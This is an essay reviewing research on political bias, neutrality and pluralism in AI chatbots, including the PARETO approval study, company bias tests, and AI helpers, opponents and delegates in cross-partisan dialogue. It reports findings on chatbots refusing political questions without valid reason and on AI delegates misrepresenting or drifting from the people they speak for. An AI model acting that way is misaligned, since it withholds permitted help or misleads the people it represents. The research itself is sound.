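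Steering a model to answer as a member of a group may produce a caricature. Wu and Bodhwani propose checking whether the instruction moves the model's answers closer to the group's. The test measures how far the model's spread of answers lies from the group's real one, first without the instruction and then with it, and subtracts the second distance from the first. A positive result means that the instruction helped. Suppose 55% of pensioners in the town support the bill, and 60% of the model's answers support it without the instruction, but only 10% do when the model is told to answer as a pensioner. The distance grows from 0.05 to 0.45, so the result is −0.40. The instruction changed the model's answers a lot and made them much less accurate. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend including questions that different groups answer alike, since a model that invents differences there is stereotyping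 people.

Every measure of coverage depends on who drew up the list of views. Fu, Son and Bogunovic call their references human perspectives, but a language model wrote the original lists and people then reviewed them. The researchers acknowledge a possible bias towards majority groups. Models tend to miss the rarest human arguments, so a list written by a model is likely to lack them too, and a model trained on that list could get a perfect score without mentioning any of them. Modular Pluralism has a similar weakness, because if a community has no model in the group, no way of merging the answers can supply its views.

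Asking people directly is better, but small samples also lose minority views. If 2% of the population hold a view, a random sample of 60 has about a 30% chance of including none of them ($0.98^{60}\approx 0.30$). A list of views from American respondents would also be a poor guide to a British dispute about the voting age. Of the 38 entries in Wu and Bodhwani's classification of research on pluralism, only four concern the Overton aim, and none of the four tests coverage for particular countries or social groups. Wu and Bodhwani propose putting the same question to several well-sampled groups and recording which views each group holds or considers defensible, including where the groups disagree about what is defensible. This would show which views have support across groups and which belong mainly to one, though someone would still have to decide whether any of them fall outside the limits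 of toleration.

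## Answering contested political questions

A developer with a fair list of views must still decide how a chatbot should respond when someone asks whether abortion should be legal or whether the government should tighten gun control. The chatbot can decline, give a view, present each side, or argue whichever side the user requests, and each policy reflects a different kind of tolerance.

Declining to answer a contested political question treats both camps alike, and users are unlikely to misread it. But Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that declining can frustrate people, keep members of a minority from learning their rights, and bias a model overall if it declines only one camp's requests. Declining is the most minimal form of the permission conception of toleration, and it does nothing to help users accept an opponent's view.

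A chatbot that gives a view on abortion and then explains why a reasonable person might disagree comes closest to toleration as Forst defines it, because its answer contains both an objection and reasons for acceptance. If Monti is right to doubt that the model really objects to the opposing view, the answer only shows what tolerance looks like. A chatbot that answers this way also brings one view to millions of people. Fisher and colleagues discuss labelling such answers as slanted, but concede that a label does not remove the potential harm. In the co-writing experiments, warning people about an assistant's bias did not reduce its influence.

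Presenting each side fits Forst's respect conception of tolerance, because both camps could share the reasons for doing so and each learns why the other believes what it does. Arguing whichever side the user requests satisfies his criterion of reciprocity, provided the chatbot argues equally well for both. It also suits Mouffe's adversaries, who want to make their own case forcefully. But it does little to make users tolerant of one another, since someone who requests only arguments for gun control may never see one against it.

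The large companies combine these last two policies. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude should give balanced information by default, avoid unsolicited opinions, and make the best case for most viewpoints on request, in terms that the people who hold them would recognise. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts both unjustified refusals and the model's own political opinions as bias.

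### Maximum equal approval

Two answers can both present each side and still differ in fairness, for example if one gives only weak arguments for gun rights. Stray proposed choosing between them by survey in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). Researchers would ask people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, then pick the answer with the highest equal approval across all sides. He calls this maximum equal approval and compares it to Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy.

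He rejected the simpler standard that a neutral chatbot never changes anyone's mind. Training a model to leave voting intentions unchanged would teach it to hide good arguments, or even to lie, whenever the facts might sway somebody.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, gave the idea a formal definition. Let $s_1(x,y)$ and $s_2(x,y)$ be the two sides' approval of answer $y$ to question $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, $\mathcal P(x)$, if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

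$$y^*_x=\arg\min_{y\in\mathcal P(x)}\left|\,s_1(x,y)-s_2(x,y)\,\right|.$$

Suppose a developer tests four answers to a question about gun control, with these invented approval rates.

| Answer | Supporters of stricter control | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for stricter control | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Argues against it | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| Refuses to answer | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
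| Presents both sides | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

Both sides rate the refusal equally, but it is not on the frontier because both prefer the balanced answer. Of the three answers on the frontier, the balanced one has by far the smallest gap between the two sides' ratings, so it is the best choice.

Maximum equal approval gives a small camp as much weight as a large one. If 80% of people support stricter control, average approval is 0.72 for the answer that argues for it and about 0.70 for the balanced answer. Training on everyone's combined ratings would therefore favour the one-sided answer, while maximum equal approval would still choose the balanced one.

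Choosing the answer with the smallest gap in approval can give a poor result when a developer has tested only a few answers. Suppose only two answers are on the frontier, with approval scores of (0.80, 0.65) and (0.64, 0.66). This rule selects the second, which lowers one side's approval by 0.16 and raises the other's by just 0.01. Maximising the approval of the less satisfied side would select the first. Stray and colleagues show that the two rules agree if there are enough slightly different answers to form a continuous frontier, because both then lead to the point where approval is equal. In their data, the choice of rule made little difference.

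### The PARETO study

Stray and colleagues surveyed 7,434 Americans on 20 issues to find out whether people who disagree can approve of the same answer, and released the 208,152 ratings as a dataset called PARETO. They used one standard survey question per issue to divide people into two sides. They collected five models' default answers to ten questions on each issue, which ranged from neutral to strongly slanted and almost all came from Reddit posts. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement.

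Each participant read one answer on each of four issues, without knowing which model had written it, and rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response". The table shows agreement with that statement on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement). The last column gives the share of issues on which each answer was the maximum equal approval answer.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues won |
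|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

Approval of the balanced answers differed between the sides by less than 5% on average, and every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. The default answers of every model except Grok appealed more to liberals than to conservatives, and GPT's had the largest gap. Both sides approved of Grok's default answers about equally but at a low level, as with the refusal in the gun control example, and these answers reached the frontier on only one issue in 20. Grok's small average gap also reflects opposite leanings that cancel out, such as a liberal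 one on abortion and a conservative one on deportation.

Each side's approval was about 0.06 (roughly 8%) lower for a balanced answer than for one that argued its own case. This drop looks small partly because participants were lenient, scoring even answers that argued for the other side close to the midpoint. The drop was a little over a fifth of the difference between their approval of answers arguing for their own side and answers arguing for the other. The participants also hadn't asked the questions themselves. If Shapira and colleagues are right that people favour agreement most when rating answers to their own prompts, the drop would be larger in ordinary use.

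Balanced answers lost 26% of conservatives' approval on abortion and 14% of liberals' approval on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". Better wording is unlikely to satisfy someone who thinks the opposing view should not be tolerated.

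Approval is also an uncertain guide to truth. The study used questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and avoided questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Stray and colleagues still expect the method to encourage accuracy, because each side will mark down misleading arguments from the other, but they have not tested this. If many people on one side believe something false, an answer that corrects them may lose their approval, and the method could then reward leaving the correction out.

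### How companies test their own models

Anthropic mainly tests whether a model argues equally well for either side. In its paired prompts method, a model receives two versions of a request, for example one from a Democratic and one from a Republican perspective on healthcare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the two responses on three criteria. The first is even-handedness, which means similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model would score badly if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party and bullet points for the other. The other two criteria are whether the responses acknowledge opposing perspectives and whether the model refused.

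In a November 2025 test using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of responses, and Llama 4 refused most often, in 9%. Anthropic reports in a 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 perform much like earlier models on prompts about bias and integrity.

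OpenAI's test examines whether the slant of a question affects the answer. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic running from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, grades each response for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting their words in scare quotes
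- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user has not asked for that
- refusing without a valid reason

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. On a scale from 0 to 1, o3 had scored 0.138 and GPT-4o 0.107. Emotionally charged questions still produced moderate bias, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses in real use show signs of political bias. However, most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If 0.5% of all responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 2% of the political ones.

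Both companies use models to grade responses, including the models' own. To check its grader, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample too, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. But models trained on similar text and ratings may share an idea of what sounds neutral, and so agree with each other while missing the same slant. They can also apply the same instructions differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders disagreed most about Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

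Stray and colleagues criticise company tests for being proprietary and opaque, for measuring only an American liberal–conservative slant, and for not using human ratings. The first criticism is unfair to Anthropic, which published its prompts and grading instructions. The other two largely hold, and PARETO shows why they matter. Newer Claude and Gemini models still appealed more to liberals by default, although their predecessors had scored at least 94% on paired prompts. A model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still lean one way when not asked to take a side. These tests would also miss the slant Tameez discusses, which comes from a chatbot's memory of its user.

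### Leanings that depend on the question

The same models can lean one way politically in one country and be near the centre in another. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested six models before Sweden's September 2026 election. They gave each model 77 writing tasks, from policy briefs to tweets, on each of 107 proposals, most of them from online questionnaires that match voters with parties. Each task came in three versions, one neutral, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the roughly 148,000 texts by stance.

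All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. "It is not possible to say that the models support any party," Bruinsma says in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). A similar US study found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest the difference arises because Swedish politics is further to the left overall.

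The party comparison is limited evidence. The study scored models from −2 to +2 on each proposal, but gave parties only −2, −1, +1 or +2. A model that always wrote perfectly balanced text would score 0 on every proposal, so it would be closest to whichever party held its positions least strongly, whatever those positions were. The researchers also had not finished checking the stance labels against human judgement.

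The position the models took depended heavily on the prompt. When a prompt called a proposal a good idea, the models supported it in 83% to 93% of their texts, depending on the model. When a prompt called it a bad idea, they opposed it in 97% to 99%. When prompts were neutral, ChatGPT wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals, while Grok wrote mostly one-sided support on 50, and no model mostly opposed any proposal.

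Part of this support probably comes from the prompts, because even the neutral form names only the proposal. A model asked for a manifesto about adopting the euro might reasonably write one in favour. The five models other than Grok tended to support both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83 on average) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although these proposals are politically opposed. Grok was more consistent, scoring −0.46 on the first and +1.92 on the second, and also took more conservative positions than the others on migration and crime.

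When users ask for advice instead of a text, models tend to recommend against change. University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots recommended a policy about 70% of the time when it was already in place, but 34% of the time when it was new. In one example from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

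The researchers collected 28,800 answers from six chatbots by running 24 such scenarios with every trade-off from 1% to 100%. Differences between the chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, so competing models seem to share the habit. Some of the habit may be a preference for saying no, since both pieces of advice about the turbines reject what the staffer asks about. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* covers another study, in which models favoured inaction more than people did and leaned towards "no" even when rewording made "yes" the equivalent answer.

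Some caution about change is reasonable, because people plan around existing rules and changing them is disruptive. But a chatbot that favours existing policy might advise keeping the voting age at 18 for the Commons and at 16 for the Scottish Parliament, even though the evidence is much the same for both. A test for left–right slant would miss this bias, because existing policy favours the left on some issues and the right on others. Seth Wynes, who led the research, suggests asking the chatbot to argue for something new.

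### Is neutrality possible?

Fisher and colleagues argue that true neutrality is impossible. One of their reasons, which the bias towards existing policy illustrates, is that even taking no position helps whichever side is already stronger. A moderate answer is not neutral either, because moderation is itself a political position, and the ideal of neutrality already favours values such as tolerance and civility. No one can fully verify that an answer is neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the intentions of the model's makers are hidden. In practice, training data and human raters add their own biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer to a particular person.

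They reply that neutrality can be a matter of degree, an idea they take from the philosopher Joseph Raz, and propose eight ways to approximate it. In a single answer, a model could refuse, give related information without answering directly, present all reasonable views, or label any slant. A whole system could treat all users alike, match each user's leaning, or disclose its own bias. The eighth approach would rely on many competing models with different leanings.

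These methods can conflict. Matching each user's leaning would produce something like the town assistant that agreed with all 10,000 residents. Relying on competition requires models that differ, and argument collapse makes it doubtful that they do. Stray and colleagues would prefer a few sources that everyone trusts over rival sources for hostile camps, though they accept that some AI should be built for advocacy.

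Stray and colleagues also avoid much of the impossibility argument by defining neutrality as keeping the trust of people who disagree. An answer does not need to come from a neutral point on the political spectrum if both sides approve of it. The impossibility argument therefore undermines a company's promise of no political bias in any direction, but it does not show that all answers are equally biased. PARETO found a gap between the sides of 0.12 for GPT's default answers and 0.01 for its balanced ones, a real difference that a developer could act on.

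Defining neutrality by approval still requires value judgements, such as giving both sides equal weight. Critics of formal equality argue that this preserves existing differences in power. Stray and colleagues answer that the less powerful side is often smaller, so it gains from equal weight, and that people often dispute which side has more power. They also acknowledge that equal approval may sometimes be the wrong measure.

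If every company adopted the highest-scoring answer to each question, everyone who asked about gun control would read the same two paragraphs. Public argument could become more uniform, even though each answer would be fair to both sides. Different answers can earn nearly the same approval, so developers could rotate among several good ones with different arguments and examples.

### Third positions

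Balancing two sides can also leave out a third view. PARETO's question on gun control offered a choice between stricter measures and broad Second Amendment rights, so a gun owner who wanted both wider ownership and stricter background checks had to pick one. However, PARETO defines the sides separately for each issue. Participants' views on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with whether they were liberal or conservative overall, so a test that divided people only into liberals and conservatives would group together people who disagree on these issues.

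Suppose a chatbot could answer a question about the voting age in two ways. The first answer presents the cases for 16 and 18, and has an approval of 0.70 among supporters of 16, 0.69 among supporters of 18 and 0.40 among supporters of 17. The second adds a short case for 17, and has approvals of 0.67, 0.66 and 0.65 among the same groups. A developer who surveyed only supporters of 16 and 18 would choose the first answer, because both groups prefer it. If the developer also surveyed supporters of 17 and wanted to maximise the approval of the least satisfied group, they would choose the second.

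Each added position makes an answer longer, so someone has to decide how many to include. Stray and colleagues suggest a method that chooses $k$ positions to represent a population of $n$ people. Any group of at least $n/k$ people with sufficiently similar views is guaranteed representation. With two positions, a group needs half the population to be guaranteed a place, while a view held by 5% is guaranteed one only if the answer includes at least 20 positions.

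This rule includes a position based on how many people hold it, regardless of how good the arguments for it are. Mill's case for hearing dissent counts against the rule, because a true opinion may have hardly any supporters. A chatbot following the rule in Britain in 1800 would probably not have mentioned votes for women. Developers could reduce the problem by letting survey participants reject both sides and write in their own position, then reserving some space in the answer for a well-argued view with few supporters.

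## Conversations between political opponents, with AI as helper or stand-in

John Stuart Mill thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them, but many people avoid such conversations. Researchers have tried giving AI three roles in these conversations: a helper that suggests how people might reword their messages to each other, an opponent that plays a member of the other side, and a delegate that speaks for someone who is absent.

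Researchers often describe the benefits of these conversations as "reduced polarisation", which can mean that people feel warmer towards their opponents, change their own opinions, or better understand what their opponents think and why. Toleration in Forst's sense requires neither warmth nor a change of opinion. Understanding supports it more directly, because it can give people reasons to put up with a view they still think is wrong.

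### Rewording messages about gun control

The best-known test of AI as a helper is described in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023). It took place in October 2022 and used GPT-3, a far weaker model than today's. The study paired 1,574 Americans, matching people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who thought the laws were about right or too strict. In randomly chosen pairs, one person had an assistant that suggested three alternatives to their first message of more than four words, and again at every other turn afterwards. One restated the partner's point, one affirmed that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit them or keep the original, and the partner saw only the final message. Argyle and colleagues report that people accepted two-thirds of the suggestions, or 1,798, but they also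 count only 899 replaced messages, so the true rate is unclear.

When a writer received at least one suggestion, the partner rated the conversation, including how understood and respected they felt, about 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted pairs did. Partners also scored 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity, the willingness to give opponents the same right to express and advocate their views that one wants for oneself. Among pairs that talked long enough for all four planned suggestions, that gain was about 6 points. People who used the assistant did not rate the conversation more highly, but their reciprocity rose by a similar amount. The assistant did not change participants' views on gun laws. Nearly three months later, the researchers found no lasting effect.

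Democratic reciprocity is close to the acceptance component of toleration, so this experiment measured something more relevant than warmth. The match is imperfect because one survey item measured whether people respect the opinions of those who disagree with them on guns, and someone can tolerate an opinion without respecting it.

### Does a politer message keep its objection?

Argyle and colleagues wanted the assistant to change a message's tone but not its content. To check this, they sorted messages by topic, such as background checks or school safety, and found the same mix before and after rewording. This check would miss a weakened objection. Suppose a gun owner writes, "Your plan would leave my family defenceless," and the assistant suggests, "I can see you care about safety, and I sometimes worry about protecting my family." Both messages are about self-defence, but only the original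 objects to the partner's plan. The reworded messages in the experiment contained more hedging and more expressions of agreement, which is consistent with some objections having been weakened.

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, tested more directly whether rewording changes a judgement, though with moral advice instead of politics. GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote comments that told Reddit users they had behaved badly in a personal conflict, making the comments more receptive, meaning that they showed more willingness to engage with the other person's view. The new versions kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases. In a separate experiment, 200 people rated receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale than the originals, and thought the person criticised would be more likely to listen. Participants who agreed with the criticism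 also preferred the receptive versions.

A comment can keep its verdict but lose much of its force. "You were wrong" and "you were perhaps a little in the wrong" would presumably count as the same verdict, so fewer than 97.9% of the objections may have kept their full force.

It also matters whether a model writes its answer before making the wording more receptive. Isley and colleagues gave models each conflict twice, once in the user's own words and once as a neutral third-person account. They scored how much less the models blamed the user when given the user's version, with 0.5 meaning no difference on balance and higher scores meaning less blame. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56. When it wrote its answer first and then made the wording more receptive, the score was 0.48. A rewording tool could similarly list the writer's claims, reword the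 message, and then check that every claim is still there and just as strong.

A helper can also improve a conversation without softening what people say. In Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen's *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (2025), 3,303 people in Britain and the United States stated a political position and then replied to a counterargument from a language model. The researchers counted a reply as high-quality if it was respectful, avoided partisan attacks, and either gave a clear reason or showed willingness to compromise. Such replies were 9 percentage points more likely when the counterargument was respectful, 6 points more likely when it used evidence instead of emotion, and 5 points more likely when it signalled openness to compromise. Evidence helped about as much in rude messages as in polite ones, so an assistant could find the gun owner a relevant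 statistic and leave her objection as blunt as she wrote it. Evidence and respect also made people more open to other viewpoints but did not change their positions.

An AI helper can add missing arguments to a group discussion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes two trials in which a bot called Alex joined ten-minute discussions about using AI in healthcare and raised points that nobody had yet considered. Alex broadened the range of arguments even when it was labeled as AI. Since models tend to miss the rarest human arguments, such a bot is probably better at adding common points that a small group has overlooked than at representing unusual views.

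### Chatbots that play the other side

Researchers can create an artificial opponent by instructing a chatbot to answer as a typical member of the other party. Many people find such a chatbot easier to face than a real opponent. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, had 608 Americans choose between a three-minute conversation with the other side about immigration and a period spent reflecting on their own death. The researchers adjusted the length of the reflection until people found the two options equally unattractive. On average, that length was 9.7 minutes when the conversation was with a human and 5.1 minutes when it was with an AI.

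In another of their studies, 500 Democrats and Republicans estimated the other party's views on environmentally friendly products before and after a ten-minute chat. After the chat, their estimates were 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale, and their warmth towards the other party had risen by 4.3 points out of 100. This study had no control group, but later experiments that did have one also found an immediate increase in warmth.

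People learned from the chatbots even though the chatbots exaggerated. Real Republicans scored 3.7 on support for green products, while the Republican chatbot scored 3.1. Democrats still benefited because their own guesses were further off than the chatbot. Someone who already knows many Republicans might have a less accurate view of them after using the same chatbot.

Chatting with an artificial opponent can also make people slightly more willing to meet a real one. After five minutes with such a chatbot, 67% of participants chose a conversation with a real member of the other party over reflecting on death, compared with 61% of those who had chatted about cats and dogs. In a study of 1,104 Democrats, a gain of about 10 points in warmth toward opponents shrank within a week to 1 point, which was not statistically significant.

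### Allies who disagree and rivals who agree

Party and opinion usually go together, so it is hard to tell which one people react to in an ordinary political conversation. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) used chatbots to separate the two in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. 1,983 US adults each chose an issue and wrote down their position. Each then had up to four exchanges with a chatbot that posed as a member of their own party or the other, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers measured affective polarisation, which is a person's warmth towards their own party minus their warmth towards the other, each rated from 0 to 100.

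People who met an agreeing rival ended up 5.3 points less polarised than those who met an agreeing ally, and people who met a disagreeing ally ended up 3.1 points less polarised than that same group. The agreeing rival mainly made people warmer towards the other party, whereas the disagreeing ally mainly made them cooler towards their own. That cooling lowers the polarisation score without improving feelings towards opponents. Participants' own positions did not change.

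Neither conversation offers much practice in toleration. If a rival agrees with a woman about gun laws, she has no opposing view to tolerate. People who talked with a chatbot rival that agreed with them also came to see the other party's position as about 11 points closer to their own on a 100-point scale. If most real members of that party disagree with them, the chatbot has misled them.

A chatbot playing a political opponent who disagrees is a better test, but the evidence from it is weaker. These conversations reduced affective polarisation by 3.0 points, but the effect disappeared when the researchers looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance. People engaged seriously with the chatbot, and their replies scored highest on a measure of discussion quality, but they were also the least willing to discuss politics with opponents again.

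This result seems to conflict with the increased willingness that Lira Luttges and colleagues found, but the comparisons differ. Luttges and colleagues' control group had chatted about pets, whereas Kim, Seckin and colleagues compared the rival with an ally who agreed about politics. Everyone in the latter experiment talked about politics, so some of the differences may have arisen because the agreeing ally made people more partisan. At least four weeks later, the reductions in polarisation had disappeared, but people who had met a disagreeing ally still saw their own party as further from their position.

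### Arguing your own side or the other

Teachers often have students defend a position they reject, hoping to make them more open-minded. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works with an AI partner. Of their 527 American participants, 469 argued with a chatbot about issues such as postal voting, and 58 wrote an essay alone. In each group, some argued for their own view and others argued against it. Two weeks later, 350 of the participants repeated the task on a new topic.

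Taken together, the AI conversations showed no advantage over the essays in reducing affective polarisation, but there were so few essay writers that the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The comparison between types of AI conversation is more reliable. People who defended their own view against the chatbot warmed more towards the other side, and moved further towards that side's position, than those who played devil's advocate.

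The likely reason is that the chatbot gave people defending their own view arguments against it, but gave devil's advocates fluent arguments for what they already believed. Devil's advocates who faced the chatbot also reported understanding the other side's perspective less than those who wrote an essay alone. A collaborative chatbot that looked for common ground helped them more than one that tried to win. Their general tendency to take other people's perspectives rose slightly between the two sessions, which may be a delayed benefit, but the researchers had not planned that analysis.

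### Warmer feelings are not enough

Zhu and colleagues also measured political intolerance and support for democratic norms. Intolerance fell during the first AI conversation, but no more than among essay writers, and it returned to its starting level within two weeks. Among people who defended their own view, those who talked with the chatbot ended up supporting democratic norms less than those who wrote essays, even though their feelings towards opponents had improved. These measures could detect harm more easily than benefit, because 40% of people started with the lowest possible intolerance score and 44% with the highest possible support for democratic norms.

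Conversations between humans show a similar gap. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* (Santoro and Broockman, 2022), members of opposing parties described their perfect day to each other. This made them warmer towards the other party's voters but not its politicians, and did not improve their attitudes to democratic accountability.

Experiments on toleration should therefore measure it directly. Researchers could ask a supporter of gun control whether a gun-rights group should be free to hire the town hall, and ask a gun owner the same about a gun-control group. They could also ask whether each still thinks the other group is wrong. If acceptance rose and disagreement did not fall, that would be better evidence of toleration than a rise of several degrees in warmth toward opponents.

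### Practising with recorded voices

Chatbot opponents express views that they may not hold, so they do not meet Mill's demand that people hear arguments from those who believe them. *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by using recordings of real people. An AI interviewer talked with 90 Americans about their lives and about whether to raise the minimum wage and whether companies should favour domestic applicants over foreign ones. An Agora user drafts a policy on one of these topics, and a language model uses the interviews to predict how strongly each interviewee would support it. The interviewees appear as avatars on a line from 0% to 100% support, and they move when the user revises the policy. Clicking on an avatar plays 60 to 90 seconds of that person explaining their experiences and reasons.

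The researchers tested Agora with 44 university students, some of whom saw only the spread of predicted support and could not hear the voices. Students who used the full version rated their own understanding of other people higher, and their policies more often acknowledged opposing views. One student said of the recordings, "you are talking to a person and not an opinion".

Both groups' policies had about the same predicted support, 70% to 75%, but some students without the voices achieved this by writing vaguely. One described adding words that "mask the meaning of the statement itself". The study encouraged this by offering $50 to the students whose policies won the most support. A better exercise would also reward students for stating accurately what remains in dispute.

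The recordings are real, but the model picks clips that fit its prediction of what the interviewee would say. When the prediction is wrong, the clips can make a person seem to support a position they reject. The predictions matched the interviewees' stated positions 82% of the time on the two original policies, but the interviewees were not asked about the students' revisions.

### Agents that speak for absent people

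Delegates let people be represented in far more discussions than they have time to join. On *Habermolt*, the public platform for AI delegates, an agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user sets, it looks for open discussions and joins those where it judges its notes to be good enough. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the proposed group statements, and may add another. A voting method based on head-to-head comparisons picks the winning statement. The user can correct any of this later, and a weekly email highlights the recent action that seems most likely to have misrepresented them.

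The delegates' opinions were often suspiciously alike. Opinions written from an agent's notes had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the specific topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. Agents that users ran themselves, probably on a wider range of models, produced equally similar opinions. The comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and people willing to complete one may hold more distinctive views. Still, the pattern fits argument collapse, and here each repeated argument is counted as a real person's opinion.

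Users rarely correct their agents. Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents ran on the platform had ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have had nothing to correct, but many may never have checked. When users do correct their notes, the change affects future discussions but does not fix similar mistakes in past ones.

*Habermolt* describes a formal standard that Jarrett and colleagues proposed in 2025 for such "digital representatives". Under this standard, an agent should lead the group to the same outcome as the person would have. An agent could meet it and still drop a minority view. Suppose 6,000 people in a consultation on the voting age favour 16, 3,950 favour 18 and 50 favour 17. If the agent of someone who favours 17 argues for 18 instead, the outcome will probably be the same, so the agent passes. A test that protected minority views would also check whether the person recognises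 the agent's opinion and reasons as their own.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans to try three ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget without a discussion. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

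The researchers' main figure, which comes from a separate questionnaire, is that delegates recovered 68% of the difference in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation. On the ten-point scale, delegates recovered only a little over half (0.8 of 1.5 points). Participants rated delegation about as fair as taking part themselves, and generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately. But one complained, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled". Because AI agents played everyone else, the study cannot show how people would feel about a delegate's bargain with real opponents.

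### Which delegates get their way

A delegate's influence depends partly on factors unrelated to the strength of its arguments. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 budget discussions among agents representing simulated people. They scored how closely a group's final budget matched a person's own preference by taking half the sum of the absolute differences between the two and subtracting it from 100. Someone who wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 would score 80 if the group gave 25 to each priority. Tests of distributional pluralism also use half the sum of the absolute differences as their measure of distance.

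Agents had more influence when they spoke later or when their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state the numbers they wanted. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those running on Mistral Large the least. In a real consultation, people who could afford a better model or knew how to instruct it would have more influence. Organisers could reduce this advantage by giving everyone the same model, limiting how much each agent may write and rotating the speaking order.

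### Do simulated debaters drift?

In a 2024 study by Taubenfeld and colleagues, which Anthis and colleagues cite, AI agents assigned different political positions drifted towards the underlying model's political leanings as they debated. If AI delegates drifted in the same way, their stated positions would converge without any of the people they represent having been persuaded.

An early experiment by Anthis and colleagues is consistent with such drift. Agents representing simulated people discussed how to govern AI swarms, which are large groups of AI agents working together. In all 1,000 discussions, the agents agreed on a policy at the earliest point the rules allowed. The researchers then switched to budgets, because with a fixed total, spending more on one priority leaves less for the others. Quick agreement does not prove drift, since almost anyone can accept a vaguely worded policy,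 and the simulated people were also generated by a language model. But a discussion about the voting age has no fixed total to force such trade-offs. An agent for someone who favours 17 might readily accept a statement about "giving young people a voice" that leaves out the person's proposal.

To test for drift, researchers could record an agent's position after each round, show the person it represents the arguments that came before any change, and ask whether those arguments would have persuaded them. This would also let the person learn from the discussion. In the human study, participants' preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part themselves and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. However, the people represented by agents were rating the discussion as it went along, so they were more involved than most Habermolt users. An agent could give an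 absent user some of the same chance to learn by showing them the strongest argument against their view and waiting for a reply before accepting a compromise.

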